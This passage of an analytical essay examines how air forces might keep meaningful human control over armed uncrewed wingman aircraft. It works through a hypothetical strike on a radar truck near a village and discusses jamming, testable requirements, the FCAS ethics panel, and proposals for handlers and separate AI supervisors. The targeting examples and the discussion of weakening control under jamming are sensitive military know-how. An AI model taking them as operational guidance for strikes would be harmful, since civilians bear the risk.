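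An enemy can also jam some links more easily than others. If a wingman is 20 km from its pilot and 100 km from a jammer, the squared ratio of distances in the formula above is 25. If it flies 100 km ahead of the pilot and is 50 km from the jammer, the ratio is 0.25, so the pilot's signal is 100 times weaker relative to the jamming. A pilot in a nearby fighter could therefore keep control through jamming that would cut off a more distant pilot.

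The reply is therefore strong for wingmen that stay close. It's weaker for the missions that make wingmen most attractive, since Rogoway expects them to fly at "the leading edge of combat", ahead of the people they protect. On those missions, the Air Force may have to choose between keeping its promise and firing the wingmen's missiles. It could keep the promise by sending the wingmen ahead as sensors and decoys and bringing them back within reach of the link to shoot, but it would give up some range.

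The choice may also come up during a war. An air force that builds its wingmen to wait for permission can presumably still change that with software, and the A-GRA exists partly to make software quick to replace. In the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, officials present fast changes to tactics across the fleet as one of its benefits. If pilots were dying because their wingmen had stopped responding, a commander would face great pressure to approve an update that let the wingmen fire without permission. This pressure is a better reason to worry about jamming than the claim that autonomy is technically necessary. Requiring the same senior review for such a change as for a new autonomous weapon would at least slow it down.

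Part of the argument depends on what other countries build, and there is little public information about China's aircraft. By the end of 2025, China had displayed several uncrewed combat aircraft at a military parade in Beijing, and its air force had released video of the GJ-11, a stealthy uncrewed jet, flying with a crewed J-20 fighter. These images show that China is working on crewed and uncrewed aircraft that fly together, but not whether a person has to approve a shot or what the uncrewed aircraft does when its link fails. American planners may assume the worst about China's rules, and Chinese planners who read White's remark about "pilot-defined parameters" could reasonably do the same about American rules.

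## Methods for designing human control in, and the case against relying on it

An air force that promises human control has to tell its engineers what to build. "The pilot shall have meaningful control" is useless as a requirement because nobody can test whether a design meets it. Researchers in the Netherlands and in a NATO group have tried to break the concept into parts that engineers can test.

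One example will serve for all the proposals. A pilot asks an uncrewed wingman to attack an air defence radar on a truck, parked 600 metres from the edge of a village. A road runs from the village past the truck. The radar guides missiles that could shoot down the pilot's flight, so leaving it alone also endangers people. The wingman carries a glide bomb that could kill anyone within 100 metres of the impact. (The numbers in this example are all illustrative.)

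### Finding the moral decisions

Van Diggelen and colleagues, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, count any decision that affects human values as a moral decision, including a decision to do nothing or to leave the choice to somebody else. Their standard requires humans to make every moral decision, although a machine may carry out a decision that a human has already made.

Designers begin by working with people who know the job to write out the mission, including versions in which things go wrong. For each step, they ask who decides, what that person knows and how much time that person has. They then list the values at stake and mark every point where two of them conflict. Representatives of civilians should take part, along with soldiers and ethicists.

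In the radar attack, the obvious moral decision is whether destroying the radar justifies the danger to the village. Going through the mission step by step turns up several others that look purely technical:

- **What the truck is.** If the software labels it a radar, everyone afterwards will tend to treat it as one.
- **Which way to approach.** A bomb whose guidance fails may land short or long, so an approach over the village puts houses on that line.
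- **When to attack.** The road may be busy at noon and empty at three in the morning.
- **How far away to release.** The longer the bomb flies, the older the pilot's information will be when it lands.

The last of these is easy to overlook but can be calculated. A car leaving the village at 10 m/s takes 50 seconds to cover the 500 metres to the danger area. If the wingman releases from 40 km and the bomb averages 200 m/s, it flies for 200 seconds, so a car could reach the danger area before impact even if the road was empty at release. From 8 km the flight takes 40 seconds, and a picture ten seconds old at release would be just recent enough.

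Releasing from 8 km brings the wingman much closer to the enemy's missiles. That would be a serious risk to ask a crew to take, but an air force could use an uncrewed wingman to protect the villagers as well as its own pilots. Somebody has to choose to do that, and an engineer who optimises the release point for the aircraft's survival has put the aircraft ahead of the villagers.

### Dividing the work

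Van Diggelen and colleagues divide tasks using *team design patterns*, which are reusable sketches of who does what and when a task is handed over. They give ten patterns, and several could fit the radar attack.

In one design, the human and the machine work on the moral task together. The wingman estimates the damage, and the pilot judges whether it is acceptable. This helps the pilot, but the researchers warn that the pilot may follow the advice blindly or ignore it entirely.

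In another design, the wingman works alone while the pilot watches, and the pilot takes over when a moral question comes up. This depends on the pilot noticing the question. In a variant, the wingman detects that a situation is sensitive and passes the decision to the pilot. It wouldn't have to weigh lives, only to detect that people were nearby. But if the wingman fails to detect a van on the road, it won't alert the pilot to it. A rule based on the map would be safer, for example one that treats every target within two kilometres of a house as sensitive, whatever the sensors detect.

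The best pattern for this attack combines a decision before the flight with another at the last moment. Planners decide whether this radar is worth attacking, from which direction and at what hours. The pilot then only has to judge whether anything has changed.

This works only for a radar that the planners knew about. For one that switches on during the mission, van Diggelen and colleagues propose forbidding the machine's use in certain conditions. They call the permitted conditions the *moral operational design domain*. Their example is the Goalkeeper naval gun, whose users allow it to fire autonomously only in open water against fast incoming missiles. Similarly, a wingman could be allowed to jam a newly discovered radar near a village, or lead the flight around it, but not to bomb it.

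An enemy who learned of this limit would place radars beside villages. The researchers acknowledge that adversaries exploit moral standards, for instance by using human shields. But enemies already exploit the restraints that the law of war places on crewed aircraft, so the limit makes an existing problem worse rather than creating a new one.

Their most doubtful pattern is the artificial moral agent, a machine that uses a model of human values to make moral decisions itself. They accept that the technology is in its infancy, but suggest that its decisions might count as indirectly under human control if all its values came from humans. This is too generous, because if the machine relies on relative weights for radars and houses that a programmer set a year earlier, no human has made a decision about the particular village it faces.

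### Trying the design on people

The last stage of the method is to test the design with operators in a laboratory, using three measures:

1. *Experienced control* is how far people feel in control, which researchers can find out with questionnaires and interviews.
2. *Moral ability* is whether they had enough expertise, time and situation awareness to decide well.
3. *Values evaluation* asks whether the team's behaviour matched its human members' values, for example by asking them afterwards whether its decisions were ethically appropriate.

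Moral ability matters most for the radar attack. A pilot could feel fully in control while looking at a picture of the road that is three minutes old. Asking pilots afterwards is also unreliable, because people can have false memories, as participants did in Mosier and Skitka's experiment.

The Dutch team tried the method on eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion in a block of flats. Unarmed, dog-shaped robots helped them search for victims and suspects. Some of the soldiers thought human control was important but did not want to have to approve many of the robots' actions to keep it. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. In response, the team added requirements to limit communication and to show where each robot was and what it was doing.

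Both findings are useful, though they come from a very early test, and both apply to a pilot with a wingman 40 km away. But all the participants were soldiers, and at a workshop a week later they ranked values such as safety and privacy on behalf of residents who weren't there. A test of the radar attack should include someone to represent the village.

The choice of measures in testing can also lead to a worse design. *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator in which participants fly a Rafale fighter against ground targets and have to avoid no-fly zones over towns. In a small first trial, participants missed 33 percent of their strikes with no help, 12.5 percent with an autopilot and 8 percent when an AI offered to take over the flying. Their rated workload fell from 14.4 to 12.6 out of 20.

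This suggests that AI can free a pilot's attention, though practice may explain some of the improvement. If participants flew the sessions in the order listed, they used the AI last in each round of an otherwise unchanged mission. The summary figures also include missed strikes but not wrongful ones, so a pilot who rightly held back because a van was driving past the radar would be scored as having failed.

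### Control over the whole life of the system

NATO's research task group HFM-330 spent four years on the same problem. Boardman and McNeish describe its approach in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, which treats the moment of firing as only one of many points where people exercise control. They warn of "nominal human control", where a human is in the system mainly to satisfy a policy and has little real influence.

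The group built on six dimensions of control from an earlier NATO team, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree. For the radar attack they become questions about the pilot:

- Freedom of choice: can the pilot refuse, wait or choose another way to deal with the radar?
- Ability to influence the system: will the wingman obey a change of plan?
- Time: is there enough to understand the request and act on it?
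- Understanding of the situation: does the pilot know who is on the road?
- Understanding of the system: does the pilot know why the software thinks the truck is a radar?
- Prediction: can the pilot foresee what the wingman will do if the truck drives off?

People other than the pilot make many of these decisions long before the flight. Ministers and senior commanders decide whether wingmen may attack targets near homes at all. Engineers decide whether the pilot can steer a bomb away after release. If they leave that out, the pilot can't make up for it. Testers then check the display with busy pilots. Before the mission, planners mark the village on the map and crews rehearse. Afterwards, analysts find out whether the truck really was a radar and whether anybody was hurt, and tell the engineers.

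Spreading control so widely invites Article 36's objection that every weapon would then count as controlled. The group's working description partly guards against this by requiring that humans can make informed choices "in sufficient time" to produce or prevent an effect. A legal review completed three years before a strike can't inform a choice about a particular van. The early stages are better understood as giving the pilot the means of control, and the Patriot cases are good evidence that a crew can't supply those means for itself.

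Boardman and McNeish leave two large problems open. People may control each system separately and still lose control when several systems interact. Circumstances may also change so much during a campaign that somebody has to reassess, quickly and in the field, whether the controls are still enough.

### Six requirements and their tests

HFM-330 also drafted sample requirements of the kind engineers put in a contract. One requires the system to provide [sufficient time] for a trained person to understand the situation, predict what the system will do, decide and act. The brackets mark a blank that each project has to fill with something measurable. For the radar attack, a project might fill the blanks as follows.

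| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| **Time to decide.** The wingman shall give the pilot at least 20 seconds to consider a request, or not ask. | Pilots fly simulated missions with their usual other tasks. Testers time each request from its appearance to the last moment when a refusal works. |
| **Evidence.** The display shall show the latest picture of the truck and the road, its age, and what the identification is based on. | Testers pause the simulation without warning, blank the display and ask the pilot for each item. |
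| **Area and duration.** The wingman shall attack only within the area, hours and directions of approach that the planners set. | Testers simulate thousands of attacks with wind, navigation errors and a moving truck, then repeat some in flight with inert bombs. |
| **Expiry.** An approval shall lapse if the truck moves 50 metres, the picture is more than ten seconds old or the link fails. | Testers cause each event at random moments between approval and release, and check that the bomb stays on the aircraft. |
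| **Abort.** One action shall cancel the attack. After release, it shall steer the bomb to empty ground until 15 seconds before impact. | Testers send cancel orders at random moments, with and without jamming, and record the latest one that works. |
| **Record.** The system shall store what the sensors detected, what the pilot saw, every order and the software version. | Investigators who weren't present reconstruct the attack from the record alone. Testers compare their account with what happened. |

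The 20 seconds should come from testing. Testers could give pilots between 5 and 40 seconds, plant errors in some of the requests, and find when extra time stops helping pilots catch the errors. At 250 m/s the wingman covers 5 km in 20 seconds, so it has to send its request at least that far before its release point, or circle while it waits.

A working abort would also relax the limit on release distance. Suppose the picture reaches the pilot five seconds late, the pilot takes 15 seconds to notice a car and react, and the bomb can't turn away in its last 15 seconds. A car that appears too late for an abort then has at most 35 seconds before impact and covers no more than 350 metres, which leaves it short of the danger area. The wingman could therefore release from much further away, provided the link holds. If the enemy jams the link, the abort requirement can't be met after release, and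 the planners would have to return to releasing from 8 km.

A design could meet all six requirements and pilots could still use it badly, so the most important test is whether pilots refuse bad attacks. To show with 95 percent confidence that they refuse at least 90 percent of them, testers need to see pilots refuse 29 requests with planted errors in a row (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047). To show a refusal rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence, they need 299 in a row. If one request in ten contains an error, the longer test takes nearly 3,000 simulated requests. That is a lot of pilots' time, but discovering the problem in a war would do far more harm.

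A project can also cheat when it fills in the blanks. For example, a programme office that is behind schedule could decide that three seconds is enough. People who need the aircraft to pass should therefore not set the pass marks.

### Europe's attempt

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) was a French, German and Spanish plan for a new fighter, accompanying uncrewed aircraft and a "combat cloud" to connect them. It was also an unusually public attempt to build ethics into a combat aircraft from the start. Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, set up an expert panel to propose ethical and legal "guard rails" (Airbus, *FCAS responsible use of new technologies*, 2020). The panel first met in September 2019, had 17 members and was supposed to last as long as the programme (Janes, 2020). Its members included people from the German defence and foreign ministries, universities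 and think tanks.

DefenseMirror's *Franco German FCAS Sets Up Expert Commission For Responsible Use of Technologies* reports the panel's stated aim as full control by a responsible human operator at all times and in all circumstances. That is at least as strong as the US Air Force's promise about its wingmen, and jamming would make it just as hard to keep.

An Airbus white paper followed in April 2021. It checked eight ways FCAS might use AI on operations against the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (FCAS Forum, *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS*, 2021), a general list that wasn't written for weapons. Airbus then hired Fraunhofer FKIE and the company DMI Solutions to build a demonstrator of explainable AI, meaning AI that gives reasons for its outputs. They were to work with former fighter pilots and members of the panel to lay the foundations for certifying and ethically approving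 the system (Fraunhofer FKIE, *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*).

By March 2023, the demonstrator was meant to show the ethically relevant requirements for AI and to make users familiar with it, according to *Ethics by Design fuer FCAS* (Grohs and Koch, 2023). The paper also lists questions to explore, including where meaningful human control is possible at all. That question is reasonable, but it is in tension with a promise of full control in all circumstances.

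The effort produced a forum, an assessment and a demonstrator. Airbus and Fraunhofer do not appear to have published the demonstrator's test results, or requirements with pass marks like those above. But they did start while the design could still change, which the Army and Raytheon failed to do with Patriot's user testing.

France and Germany then abandoned the fighter in June 2026 because Dassault and Airbus couldn't agree on who would lead the work and own the technology. Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026) reports that France now plans its own aircraft for 2040. Germany expects to decide by the end of March 2027 whether to seek a place in the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme or back a project led by Airbus, according to AviationPros' *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (2026). It's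 unclear what will happen to the ethics panel.

UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* reports that President Macron confirmed in July that cooperation on the combat cloud would continue. The cloud may be the most important part to keep for human control, because it would carry the picture of the village. If a French aircraft finds the truck and a German wingman attacks it, the pilot still needs to know how old the picture is and what the identification is based on. France and Germany, flying separate fighters, would have to agree on a rule for providing that information, and the panel that might have drafted it was German.

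### Enemark's doubts

Even with good requirements, the pilot's task may be too difficult. In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark argues that a pilot supervising armed wingmen may be unable to exercise adequate control or to bear responsibility for what the wingmen do.

He says in the wingmen's favour that a pilot flying nearby gets data a few seconds sooner than an operator on another continent, and those seconds could save a civilian who walks into the target area. But the pilot also needs time to check what the AI has found. In a busy fight, the AI may list targets faster than anyone can examine them, and a wrongly labelled one may go unnoticed.

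Overloaded pilots then trust the AI because they see no alternative. Enemark calls this trust forced and therefore false. It undermines responsibility as well as control, because a person who had no real opportunity to judge can't fairly be held responsible for the judgement. The AI can't be held responsible either, so if the bomb kills a family on the road, there may be nobody who is responsible.

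Suppose the radar's missiles are already flying toward the pilot when the wingman requests approval to bomb the radar. The pilot is turning hard, sees the words NO CIVILIANS DETECTED and approves. Enemark's description fits this case very well, because the approval is real but the pilot couldn't have done much else.

The best reply is that an air force can avoid putting the pilot in that position. If a radar is found the day before, planners can spend hours studying the village, and the pilot has only one late change to look for. If a radar appears without warning, the rule against bombing near houses means the pilot never gets the request. A commander who sent out wingmen knowing that pilots would have no time to check the wingmen's requests can also be responsible. Enemark accepts limits set in advance on time, place and type of target, but thinks that control in combat is largely a matter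 of tactical decisions. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how well the planners foresee what pilots will face.

Enemark also considers slowing the AI down to a speed that people can follow. He expects commanders to resist this because they will want to act faster than the enemy. But a designer could let the wingman evade missiles and process sensor data at full speed, and make it wait only before releasing a weapon near civilians.

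The other option is to speed up the human. Hayhurst and colleagues suggested brain-computer interfaces for exchanging data with wingmen, and Enemark devotes much of his article to rejecting them. An enemy who captured a pilot with an implant might believe the pilot could still call in a strike, and might kill the pilot or cut the device out. Other captured pilots would face the same suspicion. A designer could make the implant switch itself off, but the enemy could not verify that it had.

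His second objection applies even to devices worn on the head. If data from the AI arrived directly in the pilot's brain, the pilot might stop distinguishing the machine's conclusions from their own, and overriding the AI would no longer make sense to them. This objection is speculative, as Enemark acknowledges the whole technology is, but it's a good reason to keep an AI's recommendations separate from the thoughts of the person who judges them.

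Despite his doubts, Enemark concludes that air forces should keep requiring meaningful human control, and should require that unaugmented people can exercise it. This requirement serves more as a limit than as a remedy, since it implies that an air force should not arm more wingmen, or use them in faster fights, than an ordinary pilot can handle.

### Pilots as handlers

Pilots who can't follow an AI's reasoning in time may still be able to learn to predict its behaviour. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that people who work with opaque AI should think of themselves as handlers, like the soldiers who work with combat dogs. Handlers can't know what a dog is thinking either, but they trust their dogs because of long familiarity and learn to sense when a dog is about to misbehave.

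Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use "trust" to cover four judgements: whether someone is reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. A wingman that finds and hits every radar without ever taking the village into account is capable and reliable, but it isn't ethical in even the loosest sense. One that holds back near houses would strike less reliably, but many people would trust it more.

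Under the proposal, handlers take part while the AI is still in training, learn what data it trains on and try to trick it. During operations, they must stop a strike that looks too dangerous. Afterwards, they stay with the system to help find out what went wrong, and they have a say in any retraining. In the radar attack, a pilot who had spent months trying to fool the wingman might remember that it mistakes parked harvesters for radar trucks, and so look more carefully at a truck beside a field.

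Wood acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A fault in networked software can spread to many aircraft, whereas a frightened dog makes a single mistake in one place. An enemy can also tamper with an AI's training data. People become attached to machines, too, and Wood cites a bomb disposal soldier who ran about 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot. A pilot that fond of an uncrewed wingman might bomb the radar to save the wingman, and so lose the main advantage of having nobody on board.

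Software updates are a bigger problem than attachment, because Saab's engineers can replace an agent within days, while a dog changes little from month to month. Wood would presumably involve handlers in the retraining, and he also suggests pairing a person with a particular AI program and loading it into whichever aircraft is available. Both would help, but they would slow the rapid updates that air forces want.

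Familiarity can also make handlers overconfident. Wood values a handler's "gut feelings" as a fast check if they rest on extensive experience, but he warns that nobody can be sure how a system will behave somewhere new. An air force could test a pilot's judgment by asking the pilot, before each simulated attack, to predict whether the wingman will identify the truck correctly and what it will do if a car appears. Testers would score the predictions and repeat the test after every significant update. A pilot who predicted no better than someone new to the wingman would not yet qualify as its handler.

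Wood's account of responsibility goes too far. He holds that an AI's handler is responsible for what it does, just as a dog's handler is. This closes the responsibility gap in theory, but it could also make the pilot the scapegoat that van Diggelen and colleagues warn about. Wood can reply that his handlers get authority and knowledge along with the blame, which is fair when they do have both. If engineers change the software the night before a flight and don't tell the pilot, the engineers should be responsible for any mistake the change causes.

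### A separate supervisor

A fighter pilot may not have months to train an AI, so Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) propose in *War Elephants* that someone else do it. Their model is the ancient war elephant, which a driver, the *mahout*, controlled while soldiers fought from a tower on its back. In a modern team, "AI operators" would monitor the software's behavior and the warfighter would make the decisions about weapons.

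The operators would watch displays of what is happening inside the AI model for signs that it is struggling with something unfamiliar. They could swap it for a different model, switch to simpler software that follows fixed rules, or turn the AI off. Feldman and colleagues illustrate the danger of the unfamiliar with the siege of Megara in 266 BC, when the defenders covered pigs in tar, set them on fire and drove them at the besiegers' elephants, which panicked and fled. They want several different models available because an enemy who finds something equally strange to show a wingman could defeat every wingman running the same model.

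In the radar attack, this would relieve the pilot of judging whether the AI is working properly. An operator watching 20 wingmen might also notice that they had all begun to misread the same kind of truck, which no single pilot could see. That answers Wood's worry about copies of the same AI failing together.

But an AI can be wrong while appearing to work normally. If the truck is a harvester that closely resembles a radar, the model may behave exactly as it does with a real radar. The operator would report that everything was normal, and the pilot might take that as confirmation that the truck is a radar. The display would have to make clear that the operator has checked only the software, not the target.

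Splitting the job also means that the operator understands how the model fails while the pilot understands what the attack is for, which is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of a responsibility gap. Feldman and colleagues could reply that no pilot would understand both anyway, and that a specialist who can stop the AI is better than a pilot who can't tell when something is wrong. This is persuasive if the two train together and each knows what the other is relying on.

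Their plan for handling jamming is harder to defend. They would train "AI operator proxies" by having them watch the human operators, and place them near the fight to take over supervision when the link fails. A proxy would then guide the weapon so that the mission could continue. As a safeguard, they add rule-based software that could withdraw the weapon if it behaved oddly or had gone too long without human supervision.

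A proxy that copies a person's past decisions doesn't provide a human decision about this village, and it would probably miss the same things that person misses. Feldman and colleagues argue that some supervision is better than none when communication is impossible. But a wingman without a proxy can keep its bomb instead of attacking unsupervised. A proxy would be much easier to accept if it could only stop an attack and never start or continue one.

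Wood's handler and Feldman's operator could be the same person, since Wood also imagines officers giving orders to a handler, who then judges whether using the AI is lawful. The pilot would request the attack and the handler could refuse it, so the wingman could attack only if both agreed.

Two people who each miss half of the bad attacks would together miss a quarter of them, if their mistakes were independent. If each also wrongly blocked 5 percent of good attacks, they would together block nearly 10 percent. Blocking that many good attacks may be acceptable near a village. But the reduction in missed bad attacks depends on the two having different evidence. If both are looking at the same image of an empty road, and it doesn't show a van that the first person missed, the second will usually miss it too.
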